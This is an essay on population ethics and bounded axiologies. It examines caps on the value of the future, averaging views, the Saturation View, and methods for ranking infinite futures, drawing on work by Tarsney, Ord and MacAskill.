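If we cap good and bad separately, the future can easily contain enough good, but keeping it free enough of bad is almost impossible. A single bad star among 10²² removes four-fifths of the future's value. A fully settled universe would have to contain less than a quarter of a solar system's worth of bad things to be mostly great. A note in the edition published by Forethought, the research organisation behind the essay, puts the world's present wealth at $400 trillion. One part in 10²² of that is about four millionths of a cent.

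Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate caps are more natural, and that any low limit on how bad things can get is implausible. In a world near such a limit, adding any amount of suffering would make things barely worse, so a little extra happiness would justify it. Without that limit, the demand for purity is even stricter.

A defender could let disvalue approach its cap much more slowly than value does, but then, at small scales, a little happiness would outweigh almost any amount of suffering. Suppose the disvalue of b bad solar systems were b/(b + 10²⁰), which reaches half its maximum at 10²⁰ solar systems. A future with 1% bad stars would then be worth about half the maximum, instead of nothing. But a single solar system full of suffering would have a disvalue of only 10⁻²⁰, while a single happy one would have a value of 0.8.

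A joint cap avoids all this, and it is the only version Moorhouse and MacAskill accept as probably easygoing. But it has a defect they call scale tipping, shown in the last two rows of the table. Half a universe of misery balanced by half a universe of happiness has the same value as extinction, but adding one happy solar system makes the future worth 80% of the maximum. It is hard to believe that one solar system could matter so much amid so much suffering.

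The joint cap also sits awkwardly with very bad futures. If they have no lower limit, or a very low one, a small chance of the worst can outweigh a large chance of the best. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on the scale where the best is 1. A chance of just over one in 10,000 of the worst future would then make human extinction better than surviving, even if the best future were certain otherwise. (A note in the Forethought edition allows an exception if aliens would otherwise settle our part of space and would be even more likely to make it terrible.)

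### Where one region ends and another begins

Capping the value of each causally separate region avoids singling out humanity. But if we add the capped values, the number of regions we could fill determines whether the value of a good future levels off within our reach.

Ord shows that the extent of the affectable universe, the region we can reach, depends on the place and date from which we measure it. A signal that left this location at the Big Bang could eventually have reached galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light years away. A signal that leaves today can reach only those within 16.5 billion light years, about 2% of that volume. In roughly 150 billion years, light from the Local Group, the 55 galaxies bound by gravity around our own, will no longer be able to cross the growing gap to its nearest neighbours. Other groups and clusters will be cut off at about the same time.

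Ships at close to the speed of light could reach 99% of the affectable galaxies within 100 billion years, so our descendants could settle nearly all of them before the galaxies separate. Each settled group would then continue alone, and Ord expects most of the lives a civilisation could ever support to come after that.

The next table shows how much the choice of region matters. It divides the 20 billion affectable galaxies into regions of different sizes, applies the cap x/(x + ¼) to each, and adds the results. For simplicity, it treats every isolated group as being the size of the Local Group.

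| How we draw a region | Galaxies in each | Regions within our reach | Common-sense utopia's share of attainable value | Better: utopia or 0.001% gamble? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything we can affect from here, starting now | 20 billion | 1 | 80% | utopia |
| Everything someone could affect starting 10 billion years from now | 4 billion | 5 | 16% | utopia |
| Everything we could travel to and return from | 2.5 billion | 8 | 10% | utopia |
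| One galaxy group after isolation | 55 | 360 million | 2 parts in a billion | gamble, by a factor of 4,500 |

The gamble becomes better once our descendants could fill more than about 80,000 regions. Averaging over all regions instead of adding them caps the total, but it divides the value of every option by the same number, so the last two columns don't change. The same cap can therefore make a good society around one star either nearly the best achievable future or an almost total loss, even though the lives in those futures don't differ between the rows.

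The results are stranger still if we treat settled groups as one region while they can communicate and as separate regions afterwards. Suppose each of the 360 million groups will contain a single common-sense utopia for a fixed period. If these utopias all exist before the groups are isolated, they belong to one region and are together worth almost exactly 1. If they exist after isolation, each is worth 0.8 and together they are worth about 290 million. Delaying the same lives until the groups are isolated would make them hundreds of millions of times more valuable.

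Before isolation, causal contact does not divide the universe into separate parts. Suppose three civilisations lie in a line, with 10 billion light years between neighbours. The middle one can affect both of the others, but the two at the ends are 20 billion light years apart and can't affect each other. Any boundary that puts the two end civilisations in different regions will separate the middle one from at least one civilisation it can affect. Ord finds that the largest sphere in which every point can affect every other has half the radius of the affectable universe, or about 8 billion light years, but we could centre such a sphere anywhere.

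A theorist might instead require that events in one region can never affect another. Places must be more than 62.9 billion light years apart to meet this condition, and a sphere with that radius would hold about a trillion galaxies. Or they might think that contact by light alone is too weak to unite a region. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) argues that the events that have significantly shaped our surroundings lie within a narrower limit, set by the paths of matter and its gravity instead of the paths of light. If a region is united by significant influence, regions might be much smaller, and there would be more caps to reach.

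Relativity rules out some ways of drawing the boundary. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* discusses theories that compare infinite worlds by adding up the value inside an expanding region of space and time. For instance, a world with an endless row of happy lives contains infinitely many lives whether the row appears only once or recurs at every date. But as the region expands, the total value inside it grows much faster if the row recurs, which seems to explain why the world with recurring lives is better.

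Durations, and even which distant events happen at the same time, depend on an observer's velocity, so two observers in relative motion will draw different regions. Wilkinson shows that existing theories of this kind can then give them different rankings of the same worlds. He calls that absurd and constructs a method that he thinks avoids it.

The same objection applies to a cap on the value that exists in a region at a given time, because two people who pass each other at high speed disagree about which distant lives are happening now. They agree, however, about which events each could still affect from the point where they meet. Someone who caps regions should therefore define them by possible influence rather than by dates or distances alone. The boundary then no longer depends on velocity, but it still depends on the point from which we trace the influence.

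If each region has its own cap, the total value depends on where we draw the boundaries. A plain sum over a finite universe doesn't have this problem, because the total is the same however we divide it. A theorist could stipulate that the region is whatever humanity can affect from Earth today, but that would be a cap on the difference humanity makes, with the problems described above. People born after the regions become isolated from each other would also have no obvious reason to keep using our boundary.

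### Influence without causation

All these boundaries rest on the assumption that we can make a difference only to what we can cause. Supporters of *evidential decision theory* reject this. They hold that we should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go, even if it does not cause the good outcome. If distant civilisations resemble ours closely enough to reason as we do, our choice is evidence about theirs. Wilkinson says in a note that inflation may leave only a finite volume in our causal future, but that the problems of infinite value could return for someone who uses evidential decision theory.

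Acausal influence would affect the proposals differently. Suppose again that ten million civilisations face the choice between the common-sense utopia and the gamble, but now we know that they will all choose as we do. If we cap the value of the whole difference that our choice is evidence for, with K = ¼, then ten million utopias come within one part in 40 million of the ceiling. Choosing the gamble is evidence for about 10²⁴ flourishing solar systems, which come far closer. The gamble is therefore slightly better, since it carries little risk when so many civilisations take it.

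If we instead cap the value of each civilisation's region and add the results, ten million utopias are worth eight million and about a hundred successful gambles are worth a hundred, so the utopia is far better. A theorist who accepts acausal influence therefore has a reason to cap the value of each region rather than the difference humanity makes, but still has to say how large a region is.

Acausal influence might give even an uncapped theory diminishing returns. A note in the Forethought edition describes a hypothetical classical utilitarian civilisation that uses its resources to make deals with civilisations it can never contact. Each does what the other values, expecting the other to do the same. The civilisation would deal with the most valuable partners first, so additional resources would achieve less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that such a view would still be fussy,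 because the future would have to be organised around something very specific and unusual.

### Weighting places by simplicity

Another way to keep the total finite is to count every place in the universe but give each a weight that depends on how simply we can specify it. Choose a precise language for descriptions, written as strings of ones and zeros, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. If the shortest description of place i is Lᵢ digits long, the value of the universe is

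V = Σ 2^(−Lᵢ) vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value at that place. Each extra digit halves the weight. A standard result in coding theory guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1, even if there are infinitely many places. If no place can hold more than some fixed amount of value M, the whole universe can't be worth more than M.

Picking out one of N similar regions takes about log₂ N binary digits, so each region gets a weight of about 1/N. The weighted values add up to roughly the average value of a region. Doubling the number of equally good regions halves the weight of each and leaves the total unchanged.

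This caps value in principle, but value doesn't level off at any scale we could reach. It takes about 73 binary digits to pick out one of 10²² similar stars, and 2⁻⁷³ is about 10⁻²². If places exist whether or not anyone lives in them, their weights don't change when people arrive. Each newly settled star therefore adds about the same amount, and the common-sense utopia is again worth about 10⁻²² of full settlement.

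The weights also compromise impartiality. Infinitely many regions can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would then add up to more than 1, so some regions have to count for less than others. If we number the regions, region one billion has a much shorter description than most of its neighbours, so happiness there would count for more. People who live beside an unusual landmark might get extra weight for the same reason. Choosing a different language would change which places are favoured. If it made one region's description ten binary digits longer relative to the others, that region's relative weight would fall by a factor of about a thousand.

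The result changes if we attach the weights to lives instead of places. A larger population makes each person harder to pick out, so everyone's weight falls as more people are born. A second galaxy of equally happy people would then add almost nothing in an otherwise empty universe. If the universe already has a large enough background population, however, averaging value across people works much like adding it up.

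## Averaging, and other measures that depend on who else exists

Average utilitarianism measures a world by its welfare per being:

V = (total welfare of all beings) / (number of beings).

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for averaging. If you had to choose between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the one you chose, your expected welfare in a society would be its average welfare, so you would choose the society with the highest average. This assumes that you will exist whichever society you choose. If you were instead one of a fixed number of possible people, and never existing counted as zero, your expected welfare would be proportional to the society's total welfare. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports averaging only if there is a further reason to leave out the chance of never existing.

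Averaging also avoids what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. On the total view, any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of lives barely worth living. On the average view, the larger population is worse because its members are less happy. Both views give the same ranking when two worlds contain the same number of beings, so someone who dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion can switch to averaging without changing those rankings.

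Averaging puts a ceiling on value only if there is a limit to how good a life can be. If no life can have welfare above W, no average can exceed W. If lives could get better without limit, so could the average, because a world might contain only one person, with an extraordinarily good life. Averaging would then fail to prevent fanaticism, because a tiny chance of such a world would be better than any guaranteed utopia.

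Lifetime welfare may have no limit. If each happy year adds the same amount to a life, a civilisation could use a billion stars to keep the same people alive a billion times longer, and the average would rise in proportion. Averaging sets a ceiling only if welfare doesn't add up over a life in this way, or if we average over years lived instead of lives.

### Between the total and the average

In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed *variable-value views*, on which extra people make a world better, but by less and less as the population grows. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a similar theory in 1989. In the simplest version,

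V = (average welfare) × g(N),

where N is the number of people and g(N) rises towards a limit in ever smaller steps. For small populations g can be almost proportional to N, so the view resembles the total view. For very large ones g hardly changes, and the view resembles averaging.

The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber (2014) defended a *rank-discounted view*, which gives less weight to people who are better off than others. Order everyone from worst off to best off, and let w₁ be the welfare of the worst off, w₂ that of the next, and so on. Then, leaving out some refinements,

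V = βw₁ + β²w₂ + β³w₃ + …,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. This works like exponential discounting, with rank in place of date. The weights add up to at most β/(1 − β), however many people there are. Like averaging, both views have a ceiling only if a single life does.

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, examine how early such a ceiling could take effect. They imagine adding one person who is very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, and assume that this does not make the world worse if no one else is affected. They also assume that future people will on average be γ times as well off as the professor, with γ greater than 1. The extra life then lowers the average, so the increase in numbers must at least offset that loss.

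One formula they test, (average welfare) × N^α, has no ceiling. α must be at least 1 − 1/γ, which is about 0.67 if future people are three times as well off as the professor. With that α, about 32 million people with welfare 0.1 count as better than 1,000 people with welfare 100. Settling 10²² stars is worth about 5 × 10¹⁴ common-sense utopias, so the 0.001% gamble is still worth billions of times as much as the guaranteed utopia.

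Spears and Stefánsson find similar results for every g that rises in ever smaller steps, including those with a ceiling. If the world will contain 10 trillion people and γ is 10, then 10 trillion lives at any positive level of welfare are better than 10 billion lives roughly ten times as good. They conclude that wanting to avoid repugnant conclusions is not a good reason to choose these views.

The same test limits how close a population can have brought value to the ceiling. Suppose everyone else is γ times as well off as the professor. Under either the formula g(N) = N/(N + K) or a rank-discounted view, a short calculation shows that adding the professor avoids making the world worse only if the existing population has brought value at most 1/γ of the way to the ceiling. If the people of a fully settled universe would be ten times as well off as the professor, then on a view that passes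 the test, settling all 10²² stars would bring value at most a tenth of the way, and value would be nearly linear over the whole range we could reach. A theorist who wants a ceiling that matters at this scale must accept that adding a life that is excellent by our standards can make a wonderful universe worse.

### What a background population does to an average

Human extinction would not leave an empty world for us to average over, because past people and animals still count. Suppose that M beings exist whatever we do, with average welfare b, and we add n beings with welfare w. The average changes by

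(Mb + nw)/(M + n) − b = n(w − b)/(M + n).

If n is much smaller than M, the change is close to n(w − b)/M, so each extra life adds about the same amount. This is also true on a *critical-level view*, which adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, in this case b. If n is much larger than M, the change approaches w − b, and further lives add almost nothing. The change has the same form as the earlier formula n/(n + K), with the background M in place of K.

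Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that about 10¹⁷ people could still live if the population stays at ten billion, with each person living a century, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Suppose each has welfare 1 and the background average is 0. If the background contains 10²⁰ beings, these people raise the average by 0.000999, and doubling their number almost exactly doubles the increase, to 0.001996. If the background contains only 10¹¹ beings, they raise the average by 0.999999, and doubling their number adds only about half a millionth.

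Tarsney and Thomas prove a general version. Let X and Y be two populations that we could add to a background Z with average welfare c. If X is better than Y on the critical-level view with level c, then X and Z together have a higher average than Y and Z together, provided that Z is large enough. Let C(X) be the amount by which the welfare of X's members exceeds c, added up over all of them, and let |X| be the size of X. The average of X and Z together then exceeds c by C(X)/(|X| + |Z|). When Z is huge, the denominators for X and Y are nearly equal, so the numerators decide. Z is large enough if it has more than

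(|X| C(Y) − |Y| C(X)) / (C(X) − C(Y))

members. For instance, 100 people with welfare 10 have a higher average than 1,000 people with welfare 2. But if more than 800 beings with welfare 0 already exist, adding the 1,000 people brings about the higher average.

The theorem also covers how much better one option is than another. So if the background is certain to be large enough, averaging and the critical-level view also agree about gambles, provided we rank them by expected value. Variable-value views converge in the same way, but no single threshold works for all of them, because g can stay almost linear up to any population size. The result extends to views that subtract a penalty for inequality, if the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution of welfare and that distribution stays the same as the background grows. These views converge with a sum that may give extra weight to the worse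 off. All the results assume finite populations, and how large the background must be depends on the options.

Asheim and Zuber's view is an exception. Suppose a great many people already exist with welfare 100, and we can add either two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. If the background population is large enough, adding the two people at 99 is better on this view, because the person at 1,000 comes after the entire background in the ranking and so has almost no weight. A galaxy full of people happier than anyone else would add next to nothing for the same reason. Tarsney and Thomas also show that adding one person just below the best level in the background can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it, a result they call crazy. If the weights level off above zero, the view converges with the total view, provided that none of the added people is worse off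 than everyone in the background.

### How large the real background is

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. To estimate the number of other animals that have lived, Tarsney and Thomas multiply a low estimate of the number alive at any time by a death rate of 10% a year and by the number of years. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals over 66 million years gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, and at least 10¹³ vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰ past vertebrates. They add, with much less confidence, that if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond our reach, given the size of the whole universe.

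The next table applies these figures to the common-sense utopia. It assumes that each of the hundred billion people alive at any time lives for a century and that the society lasts a billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ lives. Full settlement consists of 10²² such societies, everyone in them is equally happy, and the background average is zero.

| Background | Number of beings | Utopia's share of attainable value | Better: utopia or 0.001% gamble? |
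|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans only | 10¹¹ | over 99.9% | utopia |
| Past mammals | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 60% | utopia |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% | utopia |
| Alien civilisations with 100 times as many lives as our full settlement | 10⁴² | 10⁻²² | gamble |

The gamble becomes better once the background exceeds about 10²³ beings. If insects can feel, those that lived in the past would probably be enough, since a common estimate is that 10¹⁹ are alive at any time.

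A future confined to Earth, with 10¹⁷ people, stays within the linear range if past vertebrates count. An interstellar future would exceed that range unless many other civilisations exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, mostly as digital minds, and Tarsney and Thomas accept that any plausible count of Earth's past animals is tiny in comparison. So whether the future could approach the ceiling under averaging depends mainly on whether many alien civilisations exist.

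The average welfare of the background population matters as much as its size. Tarsney and Thomas think that if small animals make up most of that population, the average is near zero and perhaps slightly negative, because most small animals die young. If advanced aliens make up most of it, the average could be anything. If the aliens' average is higher than our descendants' would be, averaging implies that a happy human future would make the universe worse and that extinction would be better.

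Even when making the future larger would add little value, averaging can give survival far more weight than present welfare. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much of its own welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of extinction. They assume ten billion present people with welfare 1, 10¹⁷ future people with welfare 2, and a 50% risk of extinction. With no background, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk is worth giving up two billionths of present welfare. With a background of 10¹³ beings at welfare zero, it is worth four millionths, and with 10²⁰ it is worth 2%, the same as on the critical-level view. With the background of 10¹³, a future ten times as large would hardly change the figure. Survival still matters more there than with no background, because present people are such a small share of everyone who has lived that helping them hardly changes the average.

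### Ways to shrink the background

Giving animals less weight reduces these numbers. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested counting a mouse as about a fiftieth of a person, which still leaves a background of roughly 10¹⁶. Weighting mammals by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex reduces it to about 10¹³. Both figures are large compared with the present population, but negligible compared with the population of a settled galaxy.

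Someone could instead average only over beings in our causal future, which would exclude past animals and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better. They also show that people who share this view can work against each other:

1. Anna can create one person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben makes his choice, or one person with welfare −1, who will live after it.
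2. Ben can then create three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.
3. If Anna creates the person at 0, that person is in Ben's past, so he ignores them and creates the one at 6. The average from Anna's standpoint is 3.
4. If she creates the person at −1, Ben gets a higher average by creating the three at 5. The average from her standpoint is 3.5.
5. Anna therefore creates the suffering person, although both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

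Their remaining reply is that most choices leave much of the near future unchanged, including the number of wild animals at each level of welfare. That gives a background of at least 10¹⁴ vertebrates over the next century. This background is large enough to make averaging roughly linear in everyday choices, but far too small to affect the value of settling other stars. Someone who wants averaging to have a ceiling within reach can therefore restrict the average to the causal future, if they accept conflicts like the one between Anna and Ben.

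### Suffering, manipulation and solipsism

Averaging can make it better to add suffering people than happy ones. Suppose a million people have welfare 100. Adding one tormented person at −100 lowers the average by 0.0002, while adding a thousand good lives at 50 lowers it by 0.05, so by this measure it is better to add the tormented person. If the existing people were all at −100, adding more people at −90 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

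Defenders of averaging can point out that critical-level views have similar problems, but each of those views has only one of two defects. A critical-level view implies the Repugnant Conclusion if its critical level is zero or below. If the level is positive, the view implies that for any population of suffering people there is a worse one in which every life is worth living. Averaging converges with a different critical-level view for each background population, so it has a version of both defects. If the background population is large and its average welfare is zero, adding enough people with lives barely worth living is better than adding a smaller number with excellent lives. This weakens the main reason for choosing averaging over a sum.

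People who care about averages can also be manipulated. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the neighbouring Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare near zero and send us the evidence. We would then have to act like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, because nearly everyone can be exploited in some way.

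In separate work, Tarsney has argued that averaging implies *solipsistic egoism*, the view that you should act as if only your own welfare mattered. Suppose you give probability p to being the only being who exists, and otherwise believe that there are N beings. Giving yourself one unit of welfare raises the expected average by p + (1 − p)/N. Giving other beings k units in total raises it by (1 − p)k/N. If p is one in a billion and N is 10²⁰, the unit for you is better unless the others would gain more than about a hundred billion units. The theorem about large backgrounds doesn't help, because it requires certainty that the background is large. A larger N makes the problem worse. Only projects that would add enough beings to shift the average noticeably, such as settling a galaxy in a universe without aliens, can still outweigh benefits to yourself.

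One reply is to stop ranking gambles by expected average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas mention an alternative that divides the expected total welfare by the expected number of beings. A unit of welfare for you then counts only slightly more than a unit for anyone else, so the egoism disappears. But this rule violates one of the axioms behind the gamble scale. It ranks one person with welfare 10 above a thousand people with welfare 9. If each option instead has a 50% chance of happening, with one person at welfare 0 otherwise, the first gamble scores 5 and the second almost 9, so the order reverses. Someone who makes this reply therefore can't use gambles to define how much better one future is than another.

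### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft by MacAskill, who developed its central idea with Tarsney. It begins by comparing two worlds with the same number of people. In *Variety*, people live very good and extremely diverse lives. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, even though Homogeneity has higher total and average wellbeing, distributed more equally. If civilisation can one day copy digital minds, most existing theories would imply that it should create something like Homogeneity by finding the life that yields the most value from given resources and repeating it as often as physics allows.

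On the Saturation View, the more often similar experiences occur, the less each repetition adds. Picture all possible kinds of experience as a landscape in which similar kinds lie close together. Each good experience adds an *intensity*, in proportion to its welfare, to its own kind and those nearby. A curve φ with a maximum turns the total intensity at each point into brightness. Bad experiences have a separate brightness, so that

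V = (sum of φ(positive intensity) over all kinds) − (sum of φ(negative intensity) over all kinds).

The full theory uses an integral, and can set a different maximum for each kind.

The draft's toy example arranges nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. The centre square holds only experiences with welfare close to zero, which affect only their own square. Any other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and all adjacent squares, including diagonal ones. The curve is φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Suppose there are two red experiences in a corner, with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6 in the square beside it, and a turquoise one with welfare −4 in another corner.

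1. The red experiences spread 8 units over four squares, which adds 2 to each.
2. The purple one spreads 6 units over six squares, which adds 1 to each. Four of these are the red ones.
3. Four squares therefore have positive intensity 3 and brightness 0.75, and two have intensity 1 and brightness 0.5. Together they are worth 4.
4. The turquoise one gives four squares a negative intensity of 1 and a brightness of 0.5, which subtracts 2. The world is worth 2.

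A world with only one kind of experience lights at most six squares, however many copies it contains, so its value stays below 6. A varied world can approach 9. A world with only barely positive experiences lights just the centre, so its value stays below 1, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. In the full theory, blocking it requires assuming that barely positive experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape. MacAskill defends this assumption partly by arguing that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't exist in barely positive forms.

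The value of any world is bounded, but the ceiling may be out of reach. MacAskill suggests that approaching it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If lives are the units and each can fill at most 10⁻²⁴ of the landscape, the 10¹⁸ lives of the common-sense utopia get at most a millionth of the way to the ceiling. The 0.001% gamble would then be better than that utopia if full settlement came close to filling the landscape. But MacAskill prefers to count experiences, which are vastly more numerous than lives, though many are alike, so this calculation doesn't settle the matter.

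The view gives up separability, but only where experiences are similar. If no experiences in one population resemble any in the other, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. Ancient Egyptians therefore matter to our choices only if we might create experiences much like theirs. MacAskill finds this natural, because if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, that would seem a good reason to create something new instead. He also proposes curves that stay almost straight until there are extremely many near-copies, so the view closely matches the total view for small or varied populations.

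That failure occurs everywhere in the landscape if distant beings have already filled it. In an infinite and varied universe, every possible kind of experience may occur infinitely often. Every point is then at full brightness, and on the simplest version of the view nothing we do makes any difference. The draft concedes that we may well live in such a world. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers. These leave an infinitely small gap below full brightness, so another good experience still adds an infinitely small amount.

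These small additions may make value linear again. With the toy curve, adding x to a very large intensity I raises the brightness by about x/I², which is proportional to x. The same is true if aliens have filled the landscape almost to the ceiling but its intensity is still finite. Everything we could do would then count nearly in proportion to its size, and the kinds of experience that are rarest elsewhere would count most. A kind with a tenth of the intensity of another would count about a hundred times as much.

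### Criticisms of the Saturation View

About two weeks later, MacAskill replied to the draft's critics in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*. He asked those who did not share the intuition that Variety is better to imagine an extremely long life of their own. Few people would choose to repeat their best moment for ever, even if they could never get bored, and utilitarians usually deny that the boundaries between people matter much. One reader suggested that the intuition may be about welfare. If a good life requires relationships with people unlike oneself, nobody would have a good life in a universe filled with copies of one person. The reader did not find a universe filled with copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied future.

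The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing Homogeneity with Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who thinks nature or art has value apart from welfare must accept trade-offs of that kind too. He adds that a varied life is better as a whole, even though some of its moments fall short of the best possible experience. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because nobody lives through the whole of a varied universe the way one person lives through a varied life. MacAskill replies that, from an impartial standpoint, we might think of all beings as parts of one collective person.

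A commenter named Vitalik worried that, in a world full of similar, moderately good lives, it could be better to give extra resources to a few people with unusual lives than to share them evenly. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the resources change what those lives are like, because more welfare alone does not turn an experience into a different kind of experience. When variety stays the same, inequality never makes the world better.

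The reader who raised the point about relationships also raised the problem of an infinite universe. On a separable theory, we can still say that a local improvement is good even if we can't compare infinite totals. On the Saturation View, the same improvement may have no value because of what exists elsewhere. The hyperreal version formally answers this objection, but an excellent life would still have only an infinitely small value because of beings whom nobody here could ever discover.

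MacAskill regards suffering as the most serious difficulty. If disvalue also levels off, then once enough similar suffering exists, adding any amount more can be worth it to gain one barely happy life, even though each new victim suffers as much as the first. He replies that every theory with a lower limit has this problem if we rank gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering already. With a lower limit, it can be right to accept a plan that adds one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. He could confine the problem to astronomical numbers of near-copies by setting the limit extremely low. The alternative is to count all suffering in full, but then tiny chances of enormous suffering would bring fanaticism back.

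## Whether these limits are principled or ad hoc

Chris Bertram objected that John Quiggin's restricted utilitarianism is ad hoc because it limits utilitarianism's scope just to escape the theory's absurd conclusions. A defender of linear value can raise the same objection to any ceiling on the value of the future. Four tests help decide whether the objection succeeds.

1. Is there a reason for the change apart from the conclusion it avoids?
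2. Does that reason fix the parameter, such as the discount rate, the boundary of a region or the height of a cap?
3. Does the change remove the problem that people brought it in to solve?
4. Does it leave ordinary choices, with finite and familiar stakes, as they were?

A change can pass the first test and fail the second. Kinship, for instance, is a reason to favour nearer generations, but it supports weights that level off, which put no ceiling on the value of the future.

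The two reasons that people cite most often for departing from linear value are infinite totals and fanaticism.

### Endless futures and the case for discounting

Suppose a policy affects an endless series of generations. We can write its results as a stream (u₁, u₂, u₃, …), where uₜ is the welfare of generation t. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both add up to infinity, so we can't tell from their totals that the second is better. With exponential discounting, both totals are finite and the second is twice the first.

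In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave discounting a foundation. Without assuming discounting, he set out conditions that any ranking of endless streams of benefits should meet. Continuity requires that a tiny change in every period make only a tiny difference to a stream's value. Stationarity requires that if two streams have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier should not change which is better. From these and a few further conditions, he proved that the ranking must at least sometimes favour getting a benefit earlier.

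In the simplest case, value is a weighted sum, and stationarity gives it the form u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …, with the same factor β between each period and the next. If β were 1 or more, giving every generation the same benefit, however small, would raise the total by an infinite amount, which continuity rules out. So β must be below 1, which means that later periods are discounted exponentially.

Five years later Peter Diamond proved that impartiality itself conflicts with continuity. No complete and continuous ranking of endless streams satisfies both of these principles:

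- *Pareto*: a stream is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off.
- *Finite anonymity*: swapping the welfare of any two generations makes no difference.

Both look harmless, so a proof is useful. It uses an idea from later work by the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra and assumes that all welfare levels lie between 0 and 1.

1. As c rises from 0 to 1, the constant stream (c, c, c, …) goes from being no better than a given stream to being no worse. By continuity, at some c the two are equally good, and by Pareto there is only one such c. Every stream therefore has a score between 0 and 1, and better streams score higher.
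2. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For any number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the stream in which generation t has welfare 1 if qₜ is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let B(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By Pareto, B(r) scores higher, so there is a gap between the two scores.
3. If s is larger than r, A(s) has a 1 wherever A(r) does and in infinitely many other places. After at most one swap of two generations, A(s) is better than B(r) by Pareto. The gaps for r and s therefore don't overlap.
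4. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every number r. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

These theorems force us to give something up, but it need not be impartiality. Even if we give up impartiality, the theorems don't determine how much to discount, because any discount factor β below 1 will do. A rate of one part in a trillion a year gives an endless constant flow of value a finite total, equal to a trillion years of that flow. Welfare 10 billion years from now would still have 99% of its weight. Such a rate deals with endless time just as well as 1% a year does, but hardly lowers the value of settling the affectable universe. Anyone who wants a ceiling that we could approach needs a separate reason for a higher rate.

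### Ranking endless futures impartially

Many economists and philosophers keep impartiality and accept a ranking that is incomplete or not continuous. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that nearly all proposals for extending a sum to infinite worlds agree on a principle called Sum of Differences. Under this principle, we subtract one world's value from the other's at each place and add up the differences, rather than comparing totals. For the streams (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …), the differences are −1, 1, 1 and then all zeros, because the infinite parts cancel without any discounting. The differences add up to 1, so the first stream is better.

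The method gives no answer when each of two futures is better than the other in infinitely many places. Suppose welfare alternates between 2 and 6 in one future, and between 3 and 4 in another, more equal one. The differences are −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on. Their sum can grow towards plus or minus infinity, depending on the order in which we add them. Tarsney and Wilkinson think such futures may be incomparable, which would be awkward if many real decisions had infinite effects of this kind.

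Ord's hyperreal method goes further and gives each endless future its own value. It uses the whole list of running totals rather than their limit. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and this list defines the infinite number ω. Losing the first year's welfare changes the stream to 0 + 1 + 1 + …, with running totals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each total is one less than before, so the second future has a value of ω − 1, exactly one year's welfare less than the first.

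Two lists define the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. The odd positions leave out infinitely many, so we have to stipulate whether they or the even positions are large, and all such stipulations must be consistent with one another. Mathematicians call a full set of these stipulations a free ultrafilter. Nobody can specify one completely, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain infinite sets of choices exist but gives no rule for making them.

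The stipulations can decide whether a future is infinitely good or infinitely bad. A future of alternating and ever greater joys and miseries can be written as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, with running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. Its sum is ω/2 + ½ if the odd positions are large, but −ω/2 if the even positions are. Ord prefers to accept a comparison only if it holds on every ultrafilter, so this future is neither determinately better nor determinately worse than nothing. Later theorems by William Zame and Luc Lauwers show that no method can avoid the difficulty entirely, since any ranking with Pareto and finite anonymity either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description.

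Ord's method has other gaps. When it is applied across space, the sum depends on where we start counting, and our universe has no natural centre. In Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill objects that moving an infinite array of happy planets slightly closer together could make up for adding an enormous amount of suffering. Ord acknowledges that the method also does not address fanaticism.

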